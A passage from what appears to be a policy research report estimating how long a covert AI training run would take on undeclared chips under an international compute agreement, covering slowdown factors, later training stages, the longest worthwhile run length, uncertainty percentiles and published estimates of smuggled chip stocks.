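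For a few large sites with ample fibre, a slowdown factor of 1.0 to 1.05 seems reasonable. For four to eight sites on slower links, 1.1 to 1.8 fits the evidence better. The low end combines 6% extra computation with Covenant-72B's waiting time, and the high end combines Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 with INTELLECT-1's waiting time. For hundreds of sites or more, a factor of 6 is possible, but nobody has tested a large model across anywhere near that many sites.

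## Time spent before and after the main run

Experiments come before the main run, and long-context training and reinforcement learning come after it. A company with several clusters can do some of this work in parallel. With a fixed number of chips, each stage uses chip-hours that the others need, so the time each one takes adds to the total.

### Experiments before the run

Developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run, according to Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer. Reflection tested changes to Beam's design and data on a "ladder" of smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It accepted changes that reliably reduced the operations needed to reach a given loss.

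Each model on the ladder trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so operations grew with the square of the active parameter count. If Beam used the same ratio, one test at 6 billion parameters, the top of the ladder, took (6/23.4)², or 6.6%, of the main run's operations. At equal efficiency, that is 1.4 days on all 6,144 of Beam's chips, while a test at 1 billion parameters would take about an hour. Fifteen tests at 6 billion parameters would take about as many operations as the main run.

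MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released, then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Final runs as a share of research compute spending | Total as a multiple of the final runs | Total days if final training takes 37 days |
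| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10.4 | 385 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | 8.1 | 301 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | 4.4 | 164 |

These multiples are well above Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 1.2 to 4, which was based mostly on models of the GPT-3 era. Denain and Wu warn that the multiples measure spending, not operations, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Spending is the better measure for a calendar estimate, because idle time between experiments still counts.

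The multiples probably overstate what one model needs, because research spending also covers basic research and models that the companies never released. The estimates are also very uncertain. MiniMax's share, for example, depends partly on the cost of a single video model, which Denain and Wu estimated at $5 million to $51 million.

Companies also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. A covert developer with no customers could use all its chips for research and training.

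The most detailed accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that developed the open Olmo 3 models in two sizes, each with two versions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the project took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 82% went to development, including experiments and failed runs. On 1,024 H100s, the whole project would take 339 days, including 60 for the final runs. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pretraining and over 90% for every later stage, because the final runs in those later stages were small and the team tried many recipes. The totals exclude another 4.9 million hours on AMD chips at a different site, used to generate synthetic training data.

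### Why the usual formula fails for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives the chips two jobs: generating attempts at tasks and, once a program or another model has scored them, training on them.

Training on a token usually takes six operations per active parameter. Generating the token takes two more, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts ten when a reference copy of the model also has to process each attempt. Counting only six therefore leaves out 25–40% of the operations.

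Utilization causes a much larger error. A model writes an attempt one token at a time, and for each token the chips read weights from memory but do little arithmetic with them. In Beam's reinforcement learning, 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated attempts for every chip that trained. If the model generated each token once and trained on it once, a training chip did 12 to 16 times as much useful arithmetic as a generating chip. That comparison leaves out abandoned attempts and the work of reading tool results and earlier conversation. During much of the run, the model processed more new input tokens than it wrote, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*.

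Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took 95,900 GPU-hours and trained on 18.7 billion tokens. At eight operations per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, only 1.4% of what the H100s could have done at peak speed, compared with about 28% during pretraining. Applying the rule of six and 28% utilization to the reinforcement learning would give an estimate of 3,600 GPU-hours, about 1/27 of the actual figure.

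Waiting adds to the problem, because some tasks require the model to run commands, and it generates nothing while it waits for the results. Half of Beam's attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but 2% took over an hour. About one training step in five included an attempt that had taken more than six hours.

Training steps still have to happen in order, and each one should use attempts from a recent version of the model. If every step had waited for its slowest attempt, the average wait would have been at least 1.2 hours, so four weeks would have allowed at most 560 steps. Reflection instead let attempts continue while it updated the model, so one attempt could span several versions. The tokens it trained on were five versions old on average, and Reflection had to limit how many attempts ran at once to keep the tokens from becoming too outdated.

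The Olmo 3 team used a similar method, but Morrison and colleagues found that the training chips still sat idle about 75% of the time. Adding more generating chips didn't fully solve this, because the longest attempts still delayed training. Extra chips therefore shorten reinforcement learning less than they shorten pretraining.

Failures disrupt training less during reinforcement learning. Reflection recorded 99 failures during Beam's main reinforcement learning run, but only about 16% affected the trainer and forced the whole job to restart. When a chip used for generation failed, training could usually continue during the repair.

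### Beam's later stages on the original chips

After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam on 850 billion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then on 100 billion tokens in sequences of up to 512,000. This midtraining used only part of the cluster. By the rule of six, the 850 billion tokens took 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP. Doing that in 69 hours at 13.7% MFU and 81.3% goodput requires about 1,900 chips. The same calculation gives about 1,050 chips for the longer sequences.

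| Stage | Reported duration | Chips | Days on 6,144 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 21.9 days | 6,144 | 21.9 |
| Midtraining, shorter sequences | 69.0 hours | About 1,900 (calculated) | 0.9 |
| Midtraining, longer sequences | 24.8 hours | About 1,050 (calculated) | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 4 weeks | About 10,500 | Up to 48 |
| Total | | | Up to 71 |

Midtraining would have added only 3.9 days even if it had occupied all 6,144 chips throughout. Reinforcement learning took up to twice as many chip-hours as pretraining. The 48 days are an upper figure because 10,500 was the peak number of chips, with 1,920 training and 8,576 generating. But the total leaves out a separate model that Reflection trained for safety and conversation, and the work of merging the two models.

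An estimate of Beam's pretraining alone would therefore cover less than a third of the time to the finished model. But Reflection could have stopped earlier and still had a usable model. After 79% of the reinforcement learning, Beam solved 35% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 41% at the end. Stopping then would have saved about 10 of the 48 days.

### A model with much less reinforcement learning

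Pretraining Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the running example of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's technical report, pretraining ran for 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, equivalent to 40 days on 1,024. With 35% MFU and 90% goodput, the formula gives 38 days.

The later stages took 11.5 days:

- Midtraining, with two parallel runs that the team then merged, took 1.5 days.
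- Long-context training took about 1 day.
- Post-training took about 9 days, including 5 for reinforcement learning. Unstable runs cost at least one of those 5 days.

The whole process took about 56 days, including evaluations. The team later continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 chips, which would have taken 4.6 days on the full cluster with perfect scaling.

The later stages added 29% to the pretraining time for Olmo 3, and up to 224% for Beam. Larger projects may be nearer the high end of that range. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. That model has about a thousandth of Beam's active parameters, so the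 exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

### What copying a recipe saves

Most experiments are run to find a recipe that works, so a violator who copies a published one could skip many of them. The Allen Institute for AI has released Olmo 3's training data, reinforcement learning software and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3's 56 days are a fair guide to how long a copy would take, because the team had developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one. The violator could also use the published synthetic data instead of generating new data.

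A developer copying another's methods would still have to do some of the work. The Olmo 3 team repeated its post-training stages with different settings because it had no reliable way to predict the best ones for a new base model. The developer would also have to adapt the software to its own chips and check that everything worked. Reflection tried the final software and settings at a smaller scale before committing its full cluster.

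Reinforcement learning also needs good tasks and somewhere to run them. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly a million. It found that public tasks needed extensive filtering before they were useful for a model as strong as Beam. It ran the tasks on servers in more than 20 clusters, separate from its training chips. A violator with AI chips but few ordinary servers would struggle to do the same.

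Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to confirm or reject the prediction, and MiniMax and Z.ai were both trying to build competitive products, which takes more research than copying an existing model.

The table applies these proportions to the running example. The last row assumes that development takes 82% of all chip time, as it did for Olmo 3.

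| Work done on the 1,000 H100s | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Main run only | 37 |
| Main run and later stages, in Olmo 3's proportions | 48 |
| Main run and later stages, in Beam's proportions | Up to 120 |
| Olmo 3's proportions, with all development work | About 270 |

For a violator that has a good recipe or did its experiments before the agreement took effect, 48 days is a reasonable minimum for a finished model of this size. In either case, the run would reach the 10^24 threshold after 37 days, since the later stages delay only the finished model. A violator that started from open weights would also skip the main run. Later stages of the same size would then take 11 to 83 days, depending mostly on the amount of reinforcement learning.

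## How long a developer would keep a run going

A developer with a fixed number of chips can train a larger model by running them for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten years on the example's 1,000 H100s. Nobody would plan such a run while methods are improving quickly, because a run that started later with better methods would finish first. This puts a rough upper limit on how long a run is worth continuing.

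### Why long runs get overtaken

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, but waiting lets the developer buy better ones. The developer can't change chips once the run begins.

Suppose the speed a dollar buys grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*. A run that starts T years before the deadline uses chips that are e^(−*g*T) times as good, per dollar, as those on sale at the deadline. The total work is therefore proportional to

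**T × e^(−*g*T)**

The derivative with respect to T is e^(−*g*T) × (1 − *g*T), which is zero when T = 1/*g*. A run longer than that loses more from its older chips than it gains from the extra time.

Better algorithms and rising budgets have the same effect as better chips. Their yearly growth factors multiply, so the rates add up:

**Longest worthwhile run = 1 / (*g* for hardware + *g* for software + *g* for spending)**

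Each *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. Threefold yearly progress gives ln 3, or 1.10. Using the percentage increase instead (200%, or 2) would make the limit much too short.

The argument also works without a deadline. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when to start a calculation of fixed size so that it finishes soonest. If a job would take T₀ when started now, and computing power per dollar grows at rate *g*, waiting for a time *s* means finishing at *s* + T₀e^(−*g**s*). When T₀ is less than 1/*g*, any delay makes the job finish later. When T₀ is longer, it is best to wait until the job would take 1/*g*. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, 1/*g* is 26 months, and a 41-month job would finish about three months sooner if the researchers first waited a year.

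### Published limits

The results depend heavily on which kinds of growth the calculation includes.

| Source | What grows, with yearly factors | Longest worthwhile run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Hardware (1.32) | 3.6 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Hardware (1.32), software (1.72) | 1.2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Hardware (1.32), spending (2.8) | 9.1 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All three | 6.5 months |
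| Sevilla and colleagues, added in 2026 | All three, with new chips joining mid-run | 10.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Hardware (1.35), software (3) | 8.6 months |
| Rahman | Hardware (1.37), software (3), spending (3.5) | 4.5 months |

The 2022 article took its rate of software progress from computer vision, where the operations needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years. Its conclusion still mentions a limit of 2.5 months, which predates a 2023 correction.

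Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left out spending growth because developers can probably add newly bought chips during a run, so they have no reason to wait for more money. That reasoning is only partly right if the training methods are fixed at the start. When the stock of chips keeps growing, most of the computing happens near the end of the run, so a developer gives up little computing by starting later with better methods. The equation that Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 covers this case, and it gives 6.4 months with Epoch AI's 2025 rates and 3.5-fold spending growth.

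### The limit for a fixed stock

A violator who can't get more chips gains nothing from better hardware or a bigger budget. Only software progress remains, so the limit is 1/*g* for software alone. The table also shows how many operations 1,000 H100s would do in that time at 35% MFU and 90% goodput.

| Yearly software progress | Longest worthwhile run | FLOP on 1,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 30 months | 2.4 × 10^25 |
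| 2-fold | 17 months | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 9 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 4.3 × 10^24 |

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 37 days on this stock, far less than any of these limits, so the violator would have no reason to delay it.

Waiting can help a violator who wants a capability that would take longer than the limit to reach. Suppose the model needs 10^25 FLOP with today's methods, which would take 371 days. If methods improve threefold each year, the best plan is to wait 37 days before starting, but this brings the finish forward by only two days. Waiting a full year would delay the finish by about four months compared with starting at once. If the model needs 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, the violator would do best to wait 2.2 years, and would finish 3.1 years from now instead of ten.

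Rahman uses a limit of 740 days for a developer evading the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The limit assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending, based on correspondence with Scher and colleagues. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.493, and the limit is the reciprocal of that sum, 2.03 years. Software accounts for more than four-fifths of the sum, so with no growth in hardware or spending, the limit would rise only to about 900 days.

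The proposed agreement is meant to stop progress in algorithms completely. If it succeeded, *g* would be zero and this argument would set no limit on the length of a run. An agreement that slows research therefore makes very long runs more attractive to a violator.

### How fast software would improve

With a fixed stock of chips, the limit on a run's length depends only on the rate of software progress, which is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. At 50-fold, the limit would be three months.

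These estimates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. Progress on a fixed stock of chips could be slower, because some algorithms evidently save more computation as runs get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as many to reach a better one.

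The study attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes of this kind: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The estimated total gain was 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 runs, or about 2.1-fold a year. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, progress over a decade could be as low as 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which would put the limit at 3.3 years. A covert run would be far larger than 10^16 FLOP, so it would already benefit from Transformers. But if its size couldn't grow, it would miss the part of future progress that comes from scale.

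This result was extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from experiments on tiny models. Epoch AI also thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, and points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. A violator with a fixed stock of chips could use better data, particularly if others published it.

Progress might also speed up as AI takes over more of the research, in which case *g* would rise over time and the limit would keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled this with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress became self-sustaining and kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. However, the compute in this model runs AI researchers, and a violator's chips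 can't do that work while they are training.

If an agreement restricts research but doesn't end it, 11 to 30 months is a reasonable range for how long a developer would keep a run going. The 11-month figure is based on progress continuing at Epoch AI's 2025 rate, and the 30-month figure is based on Rahman's assumption about software.

### How long real runs last

Training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models that Epoch AI studied, all released since 2020 and among the five largest when they came out. If this continues, the longest runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

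A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the length of training runs has grown 1.53-fold a year since 2018. Over the same period, the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year and their speed 1.41-fold, so longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute. A violator with a fixed stock of chips could increase only the length of the run.

Individual runs vary widely in length. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each took roughly three months or more, while two of the best-documented runs of 2026, Beam's and Microsoft AI's, each took about three weeks. Microsoft AI's run used 8,192 GB200s, according to *MAI-1*, a web page about Microsoft's models. Neither run was among the largest of the year, so they don't contradict the trend.

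### Whether developers follow the model

All these runs are within the 8.6-month limit, but this is weak evidence for the model because many other explanations would also predict runs of less than nine months. A better test is whether developers choose durations close to the best one. By the formula above, a run of length T achieves a fraction *g*T × e^(1−*g*T) of the maximum useful work that the same budget could do by the deadline.

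| Duration | Share of the best possible result |
| --- | --- |
| 21 days | 20% |
| 78 days, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 60% |
| 165 days, the high end for GPT-4.5 | 91% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 17.2 months | 74% |

Microsoft and Reflection probably weren't trying to maximise this quantity, since they fell about 80% short of the maximum. The model counts the full price of the chips against a single run, but a company can use the same chips for its next model or to serve customers. It can also earn money sooner by releasing a model sooner. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with rented chips, which is that a developer who rents would do best to wait until just before the deadline and then use a very large number of chips briefly.

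Developers also don't always wait for the newest hardware. Epoch AI measured how long after its release each chip design was still being used to train frontier models, meaning models that were among the ten largest when they came out. The median was 3.9 years for the five designs it could assess from Nvidia's V100 onward. The true figure is a little lower, because companies announce models some time after training them. New chip generations arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often wouldn't get the developer a better chip.

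Sevilla and colleagues reply to part of this criticism. They argue that many labs start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive model in any quarter will tend to come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. This could hold even if no lab calculates that length. The argument depends on competition, though, and a lone violator of an agreement might have no competitors to overtake it.

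The model therefore poorly describes how companies choose a run's length, but it is still a plausible guide to when a longer run stops being worthwhile. Most of the objections concern buying or renting hardware, so they matter less for a fixed stock of chips. The limit also isn't sharp. In the table's last rows, a run twice as long as the best one still achieves 74% of the best result, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a violator would stop at the limit.

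### What a violator would weigh differently

A commercial developer doesn't have to worry about inspectors ending the run. Suppose a violator faces a constant risk of discovery for as long as the chips are training, and discovery means losing everything. The chance of getting through a run of length T is e^(−*h*T), where *h* measures the risk. Multiplying the total work by this chance gives a new limit:

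**Longest worthwhile run = 1 / (*g* + *h*)**

A 50% chance of discovery per year corresponds to an *h* of ln 2, or 0.69. With 1.5-fold yearly software progress, this risk lowers the limit from 30 months to 11. Without software progress, the limit would be 17 months. The 50% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that idle chips carry no risk of discovery. If inspectors are just as likely to find idle chips, waiting carries the same risk as training, and the violator has more reason to start at once.

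Rahman notes that a longer run can also reduce risk, because doing the same work more slowly takes fewer chips, which makes the operation smaller and less visible. Rahman concludes that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would probably attempt runs as long as the limit. A violator whose stock of chips is already fixed can use fewer only by leaving some idle. Very long runs also lose more chips to permanent failures.

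The limit is longer if the violator can improve its methods during the run. Small changes, such as better data for the remaining steps, are easy to adopt, while a new model design usually means starting again. Suppose software improves threefold a year, and a run in progress can adopt improvements worth about 1.7-fold a year but not the other 1.7-fold. If each operation counts according to the methods in use at the time, the limit rises from 11 months to 15. If the run could adopt every improvement, there would be no reason to delay starting it, and so no limit. Expecting new chips would also lengthen the limit, since the violator could start with the chips it had and add the new ones later.

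The model also assigns no value to an unfinished run, but a violator can stop early and use the latest checkpoint, perhaps after a short final phase of training to stabilize the parameters. On 1,000 H100s, a run planned for 10^25 FLOP would pass the 10^24 threshold after 37 of its 371 days. Halfway through, it would have done 5 × 10^24 operations. The checkpoint at that point would be somewhat worse than an AI model designed for that amount of training, but it could still be dangerous. Inspectors who stopped the run in its sixth month would need to secure the saved checkpoints as well as the chips.

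## A full estimate for a covert cluster

The full estimate starts with how long a run would take on an ordinary cluster, then multiplies that by a slowdown factor for each handicap:

**Main run = base duration × failures × network × mixed chips × sites**

The base duration is C / (N × P × E), where E is end-to-end utilization. Long-context training and reinforcement learning come after the main run, so they add to the total:

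**Finished model = main run + later stages**

### Base durations

The table gives base durations at 35% and 13% end-to-end utilization, the ends of the range for large public runs.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24, the limit Scher and colleagues propose | 33–90 days | 3–9 days | 8–22 hours | 2–4 hours |
| 2.1 × 10^25, as for GPT-4 | 1.9–5.2 years | 70–189 days | 7–19 days | 1.4–3.8 days |
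| 10^26 | 9–25 years | 334–900 days | 33–90 days | 7–18 days |
| 5 × 10^26, as for Grok 4 | 46–123 years | 4.6–12.3 years | 167–450 days | 33–90 days |
| 10^27, about the size of GPT-6 Astra | 92–247 years | 9–25 years | 334–900 days | 67–180 days |

The shortest durations are too optimistic because utilization falls when that many chips share each batch, and the longest are for runs that nobody would attempt.

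### A worked case

Suppose a violator trains a model the size of GPT-4 on 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips are of several types and are split equally among four sites. For now, assume that N and C are known exactly. The low and high values in the table are meant as 5th and 95th percentiles. Nobody has measured these factors on a covert cluster, so the ranges are judgments based on the evidence for each factor. Each central value is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

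| Input | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base duration | 70 days | 115 days | 189 days |
| Failures | 1.0 | 1.34 | 1.8 |
| Network within each site | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| Mixed chips | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| Separate sites | 1.1 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Main run and later stages, as a multiple of the main run | 1.3 | 2.04 | 3.2 |

The base duration already allows for ordinary stoppages, so the failure factor covers only the extra ones. At Beam's failure rate (one every 3.1 hours on 10,000 chips), losing three hours each time would make the run nearly twice as long as one with no failures, and about 1.8 times as long as one at 90% goodput.

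The network factor is 1.0 if the chips can exchange gradients while they compute. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with a 100 Gbit/s link per server, the exchange would lengthen each step by up to about three-quarters if none of it overlapped with computing. The high value of 1.5 assumes some overlap. For mixed chips, the high value is slightly above the 1.3 that a competent team could expect. The range in the last row runs from Olmo 3's proportions to Beam's.

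Multiplying all the low values gives a main run of 77 days, and multiplying all the high values gives 1,290 days, or three and a half years. For a finished model, the same method gives 100 days to more than 11 years, a range so wide that it is nearly useless for planning inspections.

### From extremes to percentiles

The usual way to get a more informative range is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to find the spread of the results. If each input has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, you can work out the spread by hand. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and the sum of independent quantities that each follow a bell curve also follows a bell curve.

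1. For each input, take the natural logarithm of the high value divided by the low value. For the main run, this gives 0.99 for the base duration, 0.59 for failures, 0.41 for the network, 0.34 for mixed chips and 0.49 for sites.
2. Square these numbers, add them up and take the square root: √(0.99² + 0.59² + 0.41² + 0.34² + 0.49²) ≈ 1.36.
3. Halve the result and take the exponential: e^0.68 ≈ 1.97.
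4. Multiply the central values to get the median, 315 days. Divide it by 1.97 for the 5th percentile and multiply it by 1.97 for the 95th.

| | All low values | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | All high values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main run | 77 days | 160 days | 315 days | 620 days | 1,290 days |
| Finished model | 100 days | 285 days | 640 days | 1,450 days | 4,100 days |

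The multiplied extremes are so far apart because they assume that every input turns out well or every input turns out badly. Each input has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, but if the inputs are independent, the main run has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of taking more than 1,290 days. Usually some inputs turn out worse than expected and others better, so their effects partly cancel out.

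The problem grows with the number of inputs. Including mixed chips in the estimate raises the ratio between the two extremes by 40%, but the ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles by only 4%. An analyst who lists more handicaps and multiplies their extremes will therefore get a less useful range than one who lists fewer.

The high extreme also assumes that the violator doesn't react, for example by automating recovery or leaving out the slowest chips.

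The lognormal shape is a simplification that gives the failure, network and mixed-chip factors each a 5% chance of falling below 1.0, which would mean a covert cluster did slightly better than an ordinary one. Using one multiple for the later stages is also a simplification. Reinforcement learning suffers less from failures than the main run does, so the total for the finished model is probably somewhat too high. The total also leaves out experiments, which could take several times as long as everything else if the violator had no recipe to copy.

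### Inputs that move together

The percentiles are based on the assumption that the inputs are independent. That is unlikely, because several inputs depend on the same people. Even a skilled team, if it is small, may have low utilization, slow recovery and poorly balanced chips at the same time because it has too few people to work on everything.

If every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the median would stay at 315 days, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would widen from 160–620 days, the range for independent inputs, to 105–950 days. With perfect correlation, the 5th and 95th percentiles would be the multiplied extremes, 77 and 1,290 days. The right range is between the independent range and these extremes, and probably much closer to the independent range, since the quality of a network or the number of sites has little to do with the team's skill.

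Epoch AI dealt with a similar problem in *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. It modelled 2025 as three periods. Drawing each period's sales independently made the year's total look too certain, because highs and lows cancelled out, so Epoch AI multiplied the sales in all three periods by one shared random factor. A model of a covert cluster could treat the team's skill the same way.

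Combining the 13% utilization with the highest failure factor also counts some stoppages twice, because the 13% comes from Beam and already reflects its goodput of only 77%. At 90% goodput, Beam's utilization would have been about 15%.

A mixed stock of chips can also fail more often. If half of the 10,000 H100-equivalents were A100s, the violator would have about 21,000 chips. Assuming each chip is equally reliable, they would fail about twice as often as 10,000 H100s.

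Other interactions help the violator. If the four sites train separately and exchange updates only occasionally, a failure stops one site while the other three continue. Losing three hours per failure then adds about 24% to the run instead of 97%. This reduces the high failure factor from 1.8 to about 1.1, and the median main run falls from 315 days to about 245, with a range of 133 to 456.

Groups of chips within each site could also exchange their changes less often, which would reduce the load on a slow local network. If that removed the network factor entirely, the median would fall to about 200 days. But using more groups usually requires more computation, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

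Because of these interactions, an estimate should not combine a factor for separate sites from a study of rare synchronization with a factor for failures from a cluster where every chip waits for all the others. Rare synchronization requires extra computation, but it also reduces the time lost to failures, and the estimate should include both effects.

### Which inputs matter most

The worked case treats N and C as known, but a verifier would usually be less sure of them than of the slowdown factors.

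N can be very uncertain when the chips are undeclared. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of smuggled chips, for example, spans a factor of 5.5. Public records are no better a guide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems but estimates that these are only 10–20% of those that exist.

The uncertainty about C depends on what the verifier wants to know. If an agreement forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, C is exactly 10^24. If the verifier is concerned about a particular capability, C is very uncertain. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by up to about a factor of five in either direction, so the table uses a 25-fold range.

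The shares in the table come from squaring the logarithm of each ratio, as in the calculation above, and dividing by the sum of these squares. This calculation treats the inputs as independent.

| Input | High value divided by low value | Share of uncertainty about crossing a fixed threshold | Share of uncertainty about finishing a model with a given capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, C | 25 | None | 65% |
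| Chip stock, N | 5.5 | 64% | 18% |
| End-to-end utilization | 2.7 | 22% | 6% |
| Later stages | 2.5 | None | 5% |
| Failures | 1.8 | 8% | 2% |
| Separate sites | 1.6 | Under 1% | 2% |
| Network within each site | 1.5 | 4% | 1% |
| Mixed chips | 1.4 | 2% | 1% |

Separate sites contribute little uncertainty about a fixed threshold because only the waiting delays the crossing, not the extra computation.

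For a fixed threshold, the 95th percentile is 8.4 times the 5th. Knowing the number of chips, N, exactly would reduce that ratio to 3.6, while knowing both the network and mixed-chip factors exactly would reduce it only to 7.9. A verifier would therefore narrow the estimate much more by counting chips better than by studying the cluster's network.

The slowdown factors add little uncertainty, but together they multiply the central estimate of the run's duration by 2.7. A verifier who ignored them would expect the run in the worked case to take 115 days instead of 315.

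### Published estimates of undeclared stocks

The best estimate of a real stock of chips obtained outside legal channels is for those smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that they totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the same quantity. Evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains gave a median of 530,000, and evidence about sales within China gave 700,000. The largest unknown in the first estimate is how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists could have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of diverted chips. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate had a lower median, 452,000, and a similar interval of 194,000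 to 1.3 million.

Many buyers own the smuggled chips, and the estimates don't show how many chips a single developer could bring together in a covert cluster.

The most detailed estimate of a future covert stock of chips comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

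The other 1.5% could still be about 3 million H100-equivalents, since AI Futures Project, in a reply to comments, put the world's stock in the scenario at about 200 million at the start of 2029. The branch of the scenario with a covert Chinese project assumes only about 500,000, or 0.25%.

The project's range covers both figures, or nearly so. A comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes a competent effort that begins a year before the deal. The same comment gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which the project says doesn't yet account for later detection. The post reports "substantial uncertainty" and differing intuitions within the team about covert projects.

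If the distribution is lognormal, a 14-fold range at 80% confidence corresponds to about a 30-fold range at 90%. With that wider range, N would dominate the estimate for a fixed threshold even more than it does in the table above.

The next table shows how long a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, would take on each stock of chips. The last column uses central utilization and the central slowdown factors from the worked case. The two percentage rows apply the project's interval to 200 million chips.

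| Stock | H100-equivalents | Base duration | Median with slowdown factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A, 0.1% of the world's chips | 200,000 | 167–450 days | 750 days |
| Smuggled chips, low end | 290,000 | 115–310 days | 517 days |
| Plan A, covert branch | 500,000 | 67–180 days | 300 days |
| Smuggled chips, median | 660,000 | 51–136 days | 227 days |
| Plan A, median before detection | 1.5 million | 22–60 days | 100 days |
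| Smuggled chips, high end | 1.6 million | 21–56 days | 94 days |
| Plan A, 1.4% of the world's chips | 2.8 million | 12–32 days | 54 days |

The last column probably allows too little time for failures. At Beam's rate, 500,000 chips would have a failure about every four minutes, so the run would make progress only if most of the chips could keep training through each recovery. With that caveat, the covert project in Plan A could repeat the largest known training run of 2026 in roughly five to twenty months.

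### Why Plan A expects a covert project to take a decade

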